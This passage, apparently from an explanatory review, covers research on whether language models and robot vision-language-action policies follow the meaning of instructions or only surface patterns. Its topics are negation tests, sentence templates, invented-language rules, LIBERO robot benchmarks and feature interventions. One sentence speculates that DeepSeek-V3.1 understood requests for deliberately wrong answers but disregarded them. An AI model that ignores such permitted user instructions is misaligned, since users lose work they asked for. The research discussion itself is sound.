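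The small models may have failed some questions without misreading them. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off step-by-step reasoning, and for multiple-choice and sentiment questions they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers as the next token. A model therefore had to work out the right answer and choose a different one in a single step. A small model might understand "incorrectly" but be unable to do both at once, which would be an execution failure. Farajidizaji and Raina note that their figures show when models fail but not why. Letting the same models write out the correct answer first would help show whether they misread the instruction or couldn't carry it out.

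### Telling a model what not to do

A negated instruction is a natural sensitivity test, because "Use bullet points" and "Do not use bullet points" share nearly all their words. Farajidizaji and Raina included "Do not select that option" in one of their wordings, but the published averages combine it with wordings without "not".

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It consists of 1,012 instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against what models usually learn in training. Two of its eight types of instruction are mostly prohibitions. One asks for code without comments, and the other forbids common formatting such as lists or paragraph breaks. Language models marked the responses, and in a check their marks agreed with those of human experts 98 per cent of the time.

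In English, GPT-5 scored 83.74 per cent on one of these types and 72.73 on the other. Claude Opus 4, with step-by-step reasoning, scored 80.08 and 47.47. The published table lists code without comments as the easier type, but its column headings may be swapped. GPT-5's 72.73 per cent, listed under formatting, is exactly 72 out of 99, and there are 99 English items about code. GPT-4.1's 82.93 per cent, listed under code, is exactly 34 out of 41, and there are 41 English items about formatting. It is therefore unclear which prohibition was harder for the models.

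Step-by-step reasoning helped with only one of the two types of prohibition. On the type that was harder for most models, the large model Qwen3-235B scored 57.91 per cent with reasoning and 21.72 per cent without it. On the other type, it scored 79.67 per cent with reasoning and 85.37 per cent without it.

*Inverse IFEval* also asks for deliberately wrong answers, as Farajidizaji and Raina did, but from much larger models. Claude Opus 4 scored 90.32 per cent, GPT-5 75.27, GPT-4.1 30.82 and DeepSeek-V3.1 zero. A model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.1 is unlikely to have misread every request. Developers train models to be accurate, so it may have understood the requests but disregarded them and given true answers.

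The same doubt applies to the prohibitions. A model that has produced bulleted lists throughout its training may produce another even if it interpreted "do not" correctly. A tester could check whether the negation causes trouble by comparing "Do not use bullet points" with "Write in continuous prose", which asks for nearly the same thing without a negation. If the model obeyed only the second instruction, habit alone could not explain the failure.

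### Sentence templates tied to subjects

The studies so far test habits a model already has. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained a habit into a model and measured how far it extended. They studied sentence templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to both.

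A model could learn to do this if, in its training data, questions about countries often had that template and other questions rarely did. In the paper's terms, a template t is a spurious cue to a subject area d when P(t | d), its frequency within that area, is much higher than P(t), its frequency in all the data.

Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 statements from facts in Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in, a person's occupation or a book's author. Each kind of fact had its own template. They then fine-tuned pretrained models from the openly released OLMo-2 family, which means they trained them further on this small set.

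After training, the models had to complete statements in five conditions. The examples below use the template for countries, and the expected completion is "France":

- In the exact condition, the wording is the same as in training: "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".
- In the synonym condition, words of similar meaning fill the same template: "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
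- In the antonym condition, words of opposite meaning fill it: "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with".
- In the nonsense condition, random words fill it: "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
- In the paraphrase condition, the meaning stays the same but the template changes, as in a sentence stating that an association exists between Paris and something else.

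Shaib and colleagues also combined facts from one area with templates from another, for example by putting Paris into the template for genres. The table shows how often the instruction-trained versions gave the expected completion. In each cell, the first figure is for the area where the model learned the template and the second is for a different area.

| Condition | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
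| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Nonsense | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Inside the trained area, the 13B model scored 0.93 with both synonyms and antonyms, so reversing the meaning of the words made no difference. With a template from another area, these scores fell to 0.42 and 0.56. The 1B model followed surface cues even more clearly, scoring far higher with antonyms (0.90) than with paraphrases (0.53). The larger models did better with paraphrases in the trained area, but antonyms still had no effect on them.

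Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, but the nonsense condition counts against a strong version of that claim. Nonsense sentences have the same template as the others, so a model that relied only on the template should have scored about 0.93 on them. The 13B model scored 0.13, so it must have needed suitable words as well as a familiar template.

The antonym condition is also less clear than its name suggests. To "lack" a "detachment" from something is, if anything, to be attached to it, so the two reversals in the example roughly cancel out, and "France" is a reasonable completion. A plainer reversal, such as "Paris has no association with", would have been a better test, although almost any answer except "France" would then be correct.

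The fall in scores outside the trained area has a similar weakness. Shaib and colleagues kept the statements vague so that no word would give away the subject. But "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" doesn't show that the answer should be a country. After fine-tuning, the template was the main clue to which fact was expected, and changing the template removed that clue. In one published error, the 7B model completed a statement about an association "linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". The expected answer was "Spain", but a person who had never seen the training data could easily have said "province" too.

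The experiment shows that models readily tie a sentence template to a topic when the training data link them, and that increasing model size from 1 to 13 billion parameters does not prevent this. Shaib and colleagues built the link into the data, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training creates such links.

### The same test on existing models

To look for the effect outside the laboratory, Shaib and colleagues took templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. Their main results are for judging the sentiment of Twitter posts and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a template as inside the familiar area for an item if the model answered that item correctly with the template's original wording, and as outside it otherwise. Each cell in the table gives the score inside the familiar area, followed by the score outside it.

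| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, sentiment | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, sentiment | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, sentiment | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B, inference | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
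| GPT-4o, inference | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, inference | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.73 |

GPT-4o's scores with synonyms fell by about half outside the familiar area. Llama-4-Maverick's scores on the inference task hardly changed, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised the answers. Most OLMo-2 and GPT-4o scores were also lower outside the familiar area on two other tasks, one of which was summarising news articles.

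These results are much weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. The way Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates would produce a fall in performance by itself, because a model that fails an item with one wording will often fail it again when a few words change. The wording could be confusing regardless of its syntax. They also acknowledge that only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this collection, so their explanation of the other models' results is speculative. They did not test models that reason step by step.

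The samples also seem to have been tiny. All of Llama-4-Maverick's scores on the sentiment task are multiples of one sixth inside the familiar area and of one ninth outside it, as they would be with only about six prompts inside and nine outside. Such small samples might explain odd results such as GPT-4o giving the original answer more often when the inference question was reversed (0.89) than when it was reworded with synonyms (0.44).

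High scores on the nonsense prompts could come from reasonable guesses about the intended task. Given a tweet and a garbled request, a model might reasonably guess that it should judge the tweet's sentiment, much as people made guesses when Webson and colleagues gave them irrelevant instructions.

One prompt was "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", with the options positive, negative and neutral. The attitude was positive, so either "negative" or "neutral" would have been correct. GPT-4o mini replied that the attitude was positive, which answers the more common question without the "not".

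### Rules for invented languages

If a model only repeats patterns from its training data, it should fail when the correct response looks like nothing in that data. Zimmerman and colleagues tested this by describing the rules of invented languages without giving any example sentences. The experiment addressed the strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021. In this version, everything a model does comes from which words tend to occur together and from similar surface patterns in text.

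The experiment used five model settings: GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo-2-32B, and Llama-3-70B, a base model that had been pretrained but had no instruction training. Each setting produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules.

One task involves translating between two invented languages that use the same verb endings for different tenses:

| Tense | Ending in the first language | Ending in the second language |
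|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

Suppose the verb stem for "walk" is *lom* in both languages, so "walked" is *lomqw* in the first. A model that copies this word into its translation writes "will walk", because -qw marks the future in the second language. To get the correct word, *lomjx*, the model has to identify -qw as the past ending in the first language and then find the past ending in the second. The only shortcut is to match the endings by their position in the two lists, which give the tenses in the same order. Even that requires more than statistics on which letters usually occur together, since all three endings are rare in English.

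The full task combines about 15 such requirements, including changes in word order and a metaphor that links time and kinship. In all five settings, the output was closer to the correct translation than random strings were. Random strings are easy to beat, because the correct translation contains letter combinations from the prompt and a model could get closer just by repeating them.

A harder translation task removes this shortcut, since the prompt and the answer share no characters. For example, the prompt has "two" where the answer needs "2". The median similarity to the correct answer, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo-2 and Llama-3. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the answer exactly. With this many requirements, an exact match is very unlikely to come from copying or luck, so a few exact matches are stronger evidence than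 many outputs that only score better than random strings.

Three other rules concerned story writing and a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In the first, the model had to write an ordinary story. In the second, it had to do the same, but the prompt included the list. In the third, it had to write a story in a new language made from the listed pairs. The table gives the median percentage of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

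| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| OLMo-2 | 0 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.03 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3 (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The final figure for Qwen3 with reasoning is misleadingly low because the output included its reasoning in ordinary English. Without that English, the figure was 62.9 per cent. For every model except Llama-3, asking for the new language raised the use of rare pairs far more than just listing them did, so these models were not just repeating the prompt.

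Merely listing the pairs still had a small effect. This is relevant to instructions such as "Do not mention the price", which also contain the unwanted words. The prompts asked for ordinary English and did not forbid the rare pairs, so they do not directly test prohibitions. They suggest that the words in a prompt affect the output, but usually only weakly compared with the instruction.

The last two rules required the model to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with -qw. "She opened the door" might become "She opened meltedqw the door". One version also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. With this requirement, the verb pairs became less similar in meaning in all five settings. Nearby verbs in ordinary text usually have related meanings, so the models moved away from a familiar pattern because of the instruction. They also marked fewer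 verbs correctly under the stricter rule.

### What the invented languages rule out

Zimmerman and colleagues checked whether the models could have seen the tasks before. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also tested a program that predicts the next token purely from how often sequences occur in those collections. For 12 versions of the translation prompts, it predicted a token from the correct answer only once. This program is about as close as possible to a pure stochastic parrot, and it had almost no success with tasks that Qwen3 sometimes completed perfectly.

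The successes are therefore good evidence against the strong version of the claim, at least for models with instruction training. The evidence is weaker for the base model, Llama-3. It used the rare letter pairs slightly more in the new language than in an ordinary story, but not reliably more than when the prompt just listed them. It also showed no detectable success on the harder translation task. The paper says its conclusion holds even for base models, but for Llama-3 the evidence is mainly the extra verbs and the easier translation task.

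The results also don't refute Bender and Koller, who argued that a system trained only on form cannot connect language to anything outside language. A model can exchange -qw for -jx without connecting either ending to the world. Most of the tested models had also been trained on more than plain text. Zimmerman and colleagues say their results don't show human-like understanding or reasoning.

Models did worst when the answer had to use numbers and punctuation in unfamiliar ways. Writing in the new language was also harder than adding extra verbs to English, even though it involved fewer requirements, so difficulty doesn't depend only on how complicated a rule is. The models apparently find it easier to apply an unfamiliar rule when they can still write mostly familiar English. We can't tell from the outputs alone whether a model failed to understand the rule or understood it but couldn't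 write the answer.

The paper is a preprint that reports initial results from half of a larger project. The researchers describe their comparison of difficulty across tasks as exploratory because the tasks used different scoring methods. The models tested are also well behind current ones. Newer models would probably do better on the translation tasks, but that wouldn't change the finding that these older ones sometimes succeeded.

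### How a model can do both

In Shaib and colleagues' study, OLMo-2 and GPT-4o seem to react to the form of a sentence, while in Zimmerman and colleagues' study, the same models follow rules for a language that nobody has ever written. These findings are compatible if a model's next token depends on several influences at once, including familiar patterns and the content of the instruction. The strongest influence can then vary from prompt to prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues similarly propose that models may have learned useful abstractions but lack reliable control over when to use them.

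On this account, a model can follow a strange instruction more reliably than one that is almost familiar. No common response fits a request to mark irrelevant verbs with -qw, so the model has to rely mostly on the rule. "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" is nearly identical to a question the model has probably seen many times, so it may give the usual answer to that question instead. Bender and Koller expected systems trained on form to fail on requests that are new enough, and the harder translation task fits that expectation. But models can also fail on a familiar request with one important word changed.

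The same model can succeed or fail at the same task depending on how the request is worded. Farajidizaji and Raina asked the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to label sentences from financial news with the opposite of their sentiment. Its failure rate over three wordings of the request averaged 57.29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 47.46 points, which is only possible if at least one rate was below 7 per cent and at least one was above 80. The model therefore reversed almost every label it had got right under the normal instruction when given one wording, but fewer than one in five when given another, although the sentences were the same and the request had the same meaning.

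## Commands given to robots

A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns a camera image and a written command into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tune it on recordings of a robot arm doing particular tasks. OpenVLA, an openly released policy with 7 billion parameters, is a language model whose output tokens stand for movements. At each step it outputs seven numbers that describe the arm's next small movement, each with 256 possible values, then repeats with a new image.

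A robot's behaviour is easier to score than a translation. If the command is to put a bowl on a plate, the bowl either ends up there or it doesn't. But if a table arrangement always appeared with the same task in training, the policy can identify the task from the arrangement and do it without using the command.

Most of the research uses LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. It has four main suites of ten tasks each:

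- In Spatial, the robot always moves a black bowl to a plate, and the command says which bowl, such as the one on the stove.
- In Object, the robot puts a named item, such as ketchup or butter, in a basket.
- In Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, and the command might be "turn on the stove" or "put the bowl on the plate".
- In Long, most tasks have two parts, such as turning on the stove and then putting a pot on it.

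Each task normally has one command, worded identically in training and testing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes also match the training scenes, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. A policy could therefore score close to 100 per cent by memorising ten commands and ten sequences of movements.

### Do the policies ignore the command?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while changing one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the command. Rewording the command lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest effect of the seven changes. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent.

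Fei and colleagues then gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty command, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original task. They concluded that policies tend to ignore commands completely.

The paper's own figures don't show that every policy ignores the command. A policy that did would score the same when the wording changed, but the original OpenVLA fell from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent.

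When Zhou and colleagues replaced the command with "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing and moved it towards the basket. It even grasped at the usual spot after they had removed the bottle. Yet in the same paper they also report "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing".

The strongest evidence of that sensitivity comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*. They used only the Goal suite, where nothing but the command identifies the task, and tested seven policies and variants on 4,092 rewordings. All seven did worse, by 22.8 to 51.9 points.

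Changing the name of the object lowered success the most. Commands that used another name, such as "range" for "stove", succeeded 19.8 to 51.0 points less often than rewordings that kept the name. Less direct phrasing of the action also lowered success, from an average of 82.7 per cent when the action was worded as in training to about 48 per cent when the command became a question or a hint. Kim and colleagues suggest that a policy can often guess the action from the object, since there is little to do with a stove except turn it on. It can't guess in the same way what an unfamiliar name refers to, and the training data usually give each object only one name.

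To find out how the robots failed, they averaged the paths of the successful attempts at each task and measured how far each failed path strayed from that average. They counted a failure as a planning error if its path strayed further than any successful path. Between 79.5 and 95.5 per cent of failures were planning errors, which they take as evidence that the policy had identified the wrong task.

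This suggests misreading rather than clumsiness, but it doesn't establish that the robot was going for the wrong object. A robot could also stray from the usual path while trying to do the right task. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a policy still chooses the intended object when the command is reworded but does not complete the task.

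### Giving the robot another task's command

A policy that ignores its command can pass an invariance test, so Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) added a sensitivity test in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They kept the scene and the definition of success the same but gave the robot the command for a different task from the same suite. If the robot still did the original task, it hadn't needed the right command.

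The wrong command in this test was an ordinary sentence from the policy's training data, which has an advantage over an empty or nonsensical command. A policy that was never trained on empty commands may respond to one with some default behaviour, which is weak evidence of how it uses normal commands.

On the Spatial suite, the original OpenVLA (often called base OpenVLA) succeeded in 85.6 per cent of 250 attempts with the training command. One rewording, kept for the whole attempt, reduced this to 47.6 per cent. With another task's command, it succeeded only 2.4 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues define the language share as the fraction of a policy's success that depends on having the right command:

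language share = (correct − wrong) / correct

For base OpenVLA on Spatial, this share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or about 97 per cent. A policy that never used the command would have a share of zero.

They repeated the measurement on all four suites and with two other policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which has a different design. The last column gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the robot received one rewording instead of the training command.

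| Policy | Suite | Right command (%) | Another task's command (%) | Language share (%) | Change after one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97 | −38.0 |
| Base OpenVLA | Object | 87.6 | 1.2 | 99 | −15.6 |
| Base OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −36.8 |
| Base OpenVLA | Long | 55.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −19.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23 | −1.0 |
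| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2 | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −10.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8 | −3.0 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8 | 72.4 | 27 | −1.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0 | 32.0 | 67 | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2 | 0.0 | 100 | −7.2 |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0 | 58.0 | 39 | −4.0 |

This resolves much of the contradiction. OpenVLA-OFT almost ignores the command on Object, where the scene shows which item to fetch, but depends on it entirely on Goal, where the scene doesn't show what to do. Fei and colleagues averaged over all four suites and based their conclusion largely on OpenVLA-OFT, while Kim and colleagues tested only on Goal. The robot that fetched salad dressing in response to "xxx" was also doing an Object task.

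*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same difference between suites after replacing every command with a generic one such as "do something". A modified version of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time on Object but 5.4 per cent on Goal. Repeating any one of Goal's ten tasks every time could have scored up to 10 per cent.

Fei and colleagues report that an empty command seriously harmed OpenVLA-OFT only on Long, but Li and colleagues found that another task's command did little harm on Long and reduced success on Goal to zero. This remaining disagreement could arise because an empty command and a wrong one affect a policy differently, but it is hard to see how any policy could do well on Goal with no command, since all ten of its tasks begin with the same scene.

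The figures for Long also need a different interpretation, because all the wrong commands in that suite mentioned objects that weren't in the scene and so could not be carried out. OpenVLA-OFT's 87.0 per cent is how often it did the scene's usual task when given one of these impossible commands.

### What a high language share means

A low language share limits how much a rewording can lower a policy's success rate. A policy that succeeds 96.4 per cent of the time with the wrong command is unlikely to do much worse with a reworded one. The small losses in the rows with low shares are therefore almost guaranteed and are not evidence that the policy understands rewordings.

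The comparison is fairer on the Goal suite, because all three policies have a share of 100 per cent there. Rewording the command cut base OpenVLA's success by 48 per cent, OpenVLA-OFT's by 10 per cent and π0.5's by 7 per cent. The two stronger policies used the command on these tasks and still followed most rewordings. It is unclear why OpenVLA-OFT does so much better than base OpenVLA, because the two differ in several ways, including the wrist camera.

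The drop in score also depends on what the rewording changes. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points in the tests by Kim and colleagues but only 10.4 in those by Li and colleagues, whose rewordings were meant to keep every object reference. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which ran policies on both *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-Para*, similarly warns that a single score for language robustness would depend heavily on how the testers reworded the commands.

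A share of 97 per cent shows that base OpenVLA needs the right command to do the task, but not that it understands the command. The test records only whether the robot did the original task, so a robot that froze when given the wrong command would get the same score as one that correctly carried out that command.

Base OpenVLA's 76.0 per cent success on Goal with the training commands is stronger evidence of understanding, because the policy did different things in the same scene depending on the command. But a lookup table linking ten memorised strings to ten sequences of movements could do the same. Rewording the commands would make such a table fail, and it cut base OpenVLA's success by nearly half.

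On Spatial, replacing words with near-synonyms, such as "retrieve" for "pick up", lowered base OpenVLA's score by 14.8 points. Typing errors and similar noise lowered it by 28.8 points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 48.0. One restructured command included the words "there is a black bowl, and its new spot is on the plate". Few people would phrase a request like that, though most could probably follow it.

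Of the four patterns of invariance and sensitivity, base OpenVLA fits the one for systems whose behaviour changes under rewording, which is much closer to following surface cues than to following the meaning. It still succeeded with nearly half of the rewordings, and its losses varied widely by task, so it isn't a pure lookup table. On one Spatial task, success fell from 100 to 32 per cent, while on another it stayed at 84 per cent. Each figure is based on only 25 attempts.

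### Did the rewordings keep the meaning?

A language model wrote the rewordings, and a second model rejected those it classified as changing the task. For example, it rejected "drop" where the original asked the robot to place something carefully. One author then checked the 240 rewordings used in the tests, without seeing which type or suite each came from, and judged that 78 of them, or 32 per cent, still changed the task.

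That is a large share, but it doesn't explain the losses. In the attempts whose rewording the author had accepted, base OpenVLA still lost 35.7 points on Spatial, instead of 38.0, and 31.8 on Goal, instead of 36.8.

The judgements also allow a more direct test for shallow processing. For base OpenVLA, rewordings that shared more letter sequences with the training command tended to reduce performance less, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The author's judgement of whether a rewording kept the same meaning had no correlation with the reduction (0.00). If the policy followed meaning, the reduction should depend on that judgement rather than on shared letter sequences.

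This evidence is suggestive at best. Each rewording had only about eight attempts, and the pooled figures mix suites and types of rewording. On the Goal suite alone, base OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the rewordings that the author judged to change the task and 31.8 on the others, so meaning may have mattered there. The author made these judgements alone, knowing the expected result.

### Voting over several rewordings

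Language models often do better if a tester samples several answers and takes the most common one. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent for robots. At every step, they gave the policy several versions of the command and collected the movement it proposed for each. Proposed movements are rarely identical, so instead of counting votes, they had the robot make the movement with the smallest total distance to the others. The table shows the results for base OpenVLA on Spatial.

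| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Training command | 85.6 |
| One rewording | 47.6 |
| Vote among the training command and three rewordings | 68.8 |
| Vote among three rewordings | 53.2 |
| The rewording that gives the most confident proposal | 57.6 |
| Vote among four random samples from one rewording | 58.0 |
| Vote among four random samples from the training command | 86.4 |

The apparent partial recovery to 68.8 per cent depends on including the training command in the vote, and a real user would not know that command. A vote among rewordings alone scored 5.6 points higher than a single rewording, which could be due to chance, and 32.4 points lower than the training command.

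To see why, suppose that a* is the correct movement. The movement proposed for version k of the command is a* + bₖ + εₖ, where bₖ is a consistent error that the wording causes and εₖ is random error that averages to zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of K proposals is:

‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖²

Adding voters shrinks the second term, but it shrinks the first only if the consistent errors cancel out. For example, if three rewordings send the gripper 3, 4 and 5 centimetres too far left, their average is still 4 centimetres off. Averaging would help if the rewordings sent it in different directions.

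The formula describes averaging the proposals rather than choosing the most central one, but both methods use the same proposals. The results fit the explanation. Voting among random samples from one rewording raised success from 47.6 to 58.0 per cent, so some of the error was random, but the policy still scored far lower than it did with the training command.

The policy's confidence didn't reliably identify the best command either. When Li and colleagues included the training command among four versions, the policy was most confident in it at only 37 per cent of the steps, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

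### Training on varied wordings

If a policy has been trained on only one wording for each task, an obvious remedy is to train it on more. But the commands in robot training datasets currently vary little in wording. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2 per cent of the commands in such datasets were linguistically unique.

Li and colleagues trained base OpenVLA further on the same recordings of Spatial tasks, replacing the commands with 210 rewordings. They trained a second copy for just as long on the original commands, to check whether extra training alone would help. They also held back more conversational rewordings, with openings such as "could you", for testing. The next table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

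| Version of base OpenVLA | Training command | Rewording | Rewording kept out of training | Another task's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Trained on rewordings | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |
| Trained on original commands | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | not tested |

Before training on rewordings, the policy scored 38.0 points lower when a command was reworded. After that training, it scored 2.0 points higher with reworded commands than with the original ones, on which it scored 81.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +8.0, so the safe conclusion is that the loss disappeared. In a second training run, the difference was −2.0 points. A copy of the policy trained on the original commands instead still scored 32.0 points lower with rewordings, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

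The rewordings in the third column of the table were used in training, so success with them could be partly due to memorisation. The fourth column is better evidence, because the policy did equally well with rewordings that were not used in training. The remedy also worked on Goal, where it reduced base OpenVLA's loss from 36.8 to 4.0 points.

A policy could also learn to ignore the command, and then rewording would not affect it. Li and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test with another task's command. The retrained policy succeeded only 2.8 per cent of the time, so its language share was still (81.6 − 2.8) / 81.6, or 97 per cent. On Goal, it never succeeded with the wrong command.

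This check would catch a policy that had stopped using the command, but it could miss one that no longer responded to small differences in meaning. That is a real risk because the training set paired the original movements with some rewordings that the author later judged to change the task. After training, the policy did the original task only 1.9 points less often with those rewordings than with the training command. It may have learned to ignore changes that matter, or the author may have judged the rewordings too strictly. Li and colleagues leave the question open. A finer sensitivity test could help answer it, such as asking for the bowl "on the stove" or "next to the stove" in a scene with a bowl in each place.

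These experiments all took place in simulation. Models from a single company wrote and screened every rewording, including those held out for testing, so a policy that handles them may still fail on commands people would actually give. The tested policies were fine-tuned on only ten commands, and the losses may be smaller for policies trained on more varied language.

Other remedies do not change the policy. One replaces the user's words with the closest training command. Matching by letter sequences picked the right command for 95.5 per cent of 1,398 rewordings, but for only 75.7 per cent of the restructured commands on Spatial, where base OpenVLA needed the most help. A wrong match would give the robot the command for a different task. The method also assumes that the user wants one of ten known tasks.

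*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which a separate planner breaks the user's request into steps. The component that moves the robot receives only the planner's language, so it doesn't have to handle users' rewordings. Whether the robot follows the meaning of "Put the bowl on the range" therefore depends on the planner, which needs its own tests for shallow processing.

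## Evidence from inside the models

Suppose a language model correctly completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. It may have learned a separate list of opposites for each language. Or it may turn all three sentences into much the same internal state, find the opposite there, and then put it into the right language. The answers would be the same either way, so the output tests in the earlier sections could not distinguish the two. Researchers can sometimes distinguish them by measuring or changing what happens inside the model.

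### Probes and interventions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. It uses the last layer's activations to compute the probability of each possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier or formula that reads information from the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model keeps track of how many names a text contains. They record the activations h for texts in which they know the number n, then choose weights w and a constant b so that

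n ≈ w · h + b

If the formula also works on new texts, the activations contain information about the number of names, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, a car's odometer helps a mechanic estimate how worn the engine is, but changing the reading would not affect the engine.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its activations while it runs, keep the prompt the same, and observe the output. The output should change in the way they predicted, because almost any damage to the activations can change it in some way.

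### One concept in several languages

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in four models. They measured how similar the activations were at each layer, then subtracted the average similarity for mismatched sentences. In all four models, activations were more similar for translations than for mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

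Two sentences on the same topic might have similar activations even if they meant different things. Another of their tests, in English only, addresses this by applying a sensitivity test to the activations instead of the output. They compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation stating who sold what to whom. They then swapped the two names in the notation, which kept the words but made Evelyn the seller. The sentences were closer to the correct notation than to the swapped one, except in BLOOM, the weakest model, which did little better than chance.

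Wu and colleagues then intervened, because the similarity could have been a by-product of training with no effect on what the models write. They subtracted Llama-3's activations for "Bad" from those for "Good" and added a multiple of the difference while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese texts:

h → h + α(h_Good − h_Bad)

The continuations became more positive, and reversing the difference made them more negative. The English words worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones and did little harm to fluency. But sentiment is a very coarse part of meaning, and a model could share it across languages without sharing much else.

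In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed specific features in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model developed by Anthropic, where they work. A single number in a model's activations rarely stands for one thing, so to find these features they trained a more readable "replacement model" to imitate parts of Claude. It has 30 million features, each active on only some texts, and researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

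For the question about the opposite of "small", they found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language. They tested the first group as follows:

1. They gave the model an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" and recorded which features were active where the antonym features had been.
2. They gave it the prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, they suppressed the antonym features and activated the synonym features from the English prompt.
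3. The model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.

The researchers then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

Features taken from an English prompt had a sensible effect on the French and Chinese answers, which separate lists of opposites for each language can't explain. However, the answer changed only when the synonym features were about four times as active as normal, and the main experiment used six times, which are levels the model doesn't normally reach. The sharing between languages was also partial. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed to be shared, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified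 diagrams for all three.

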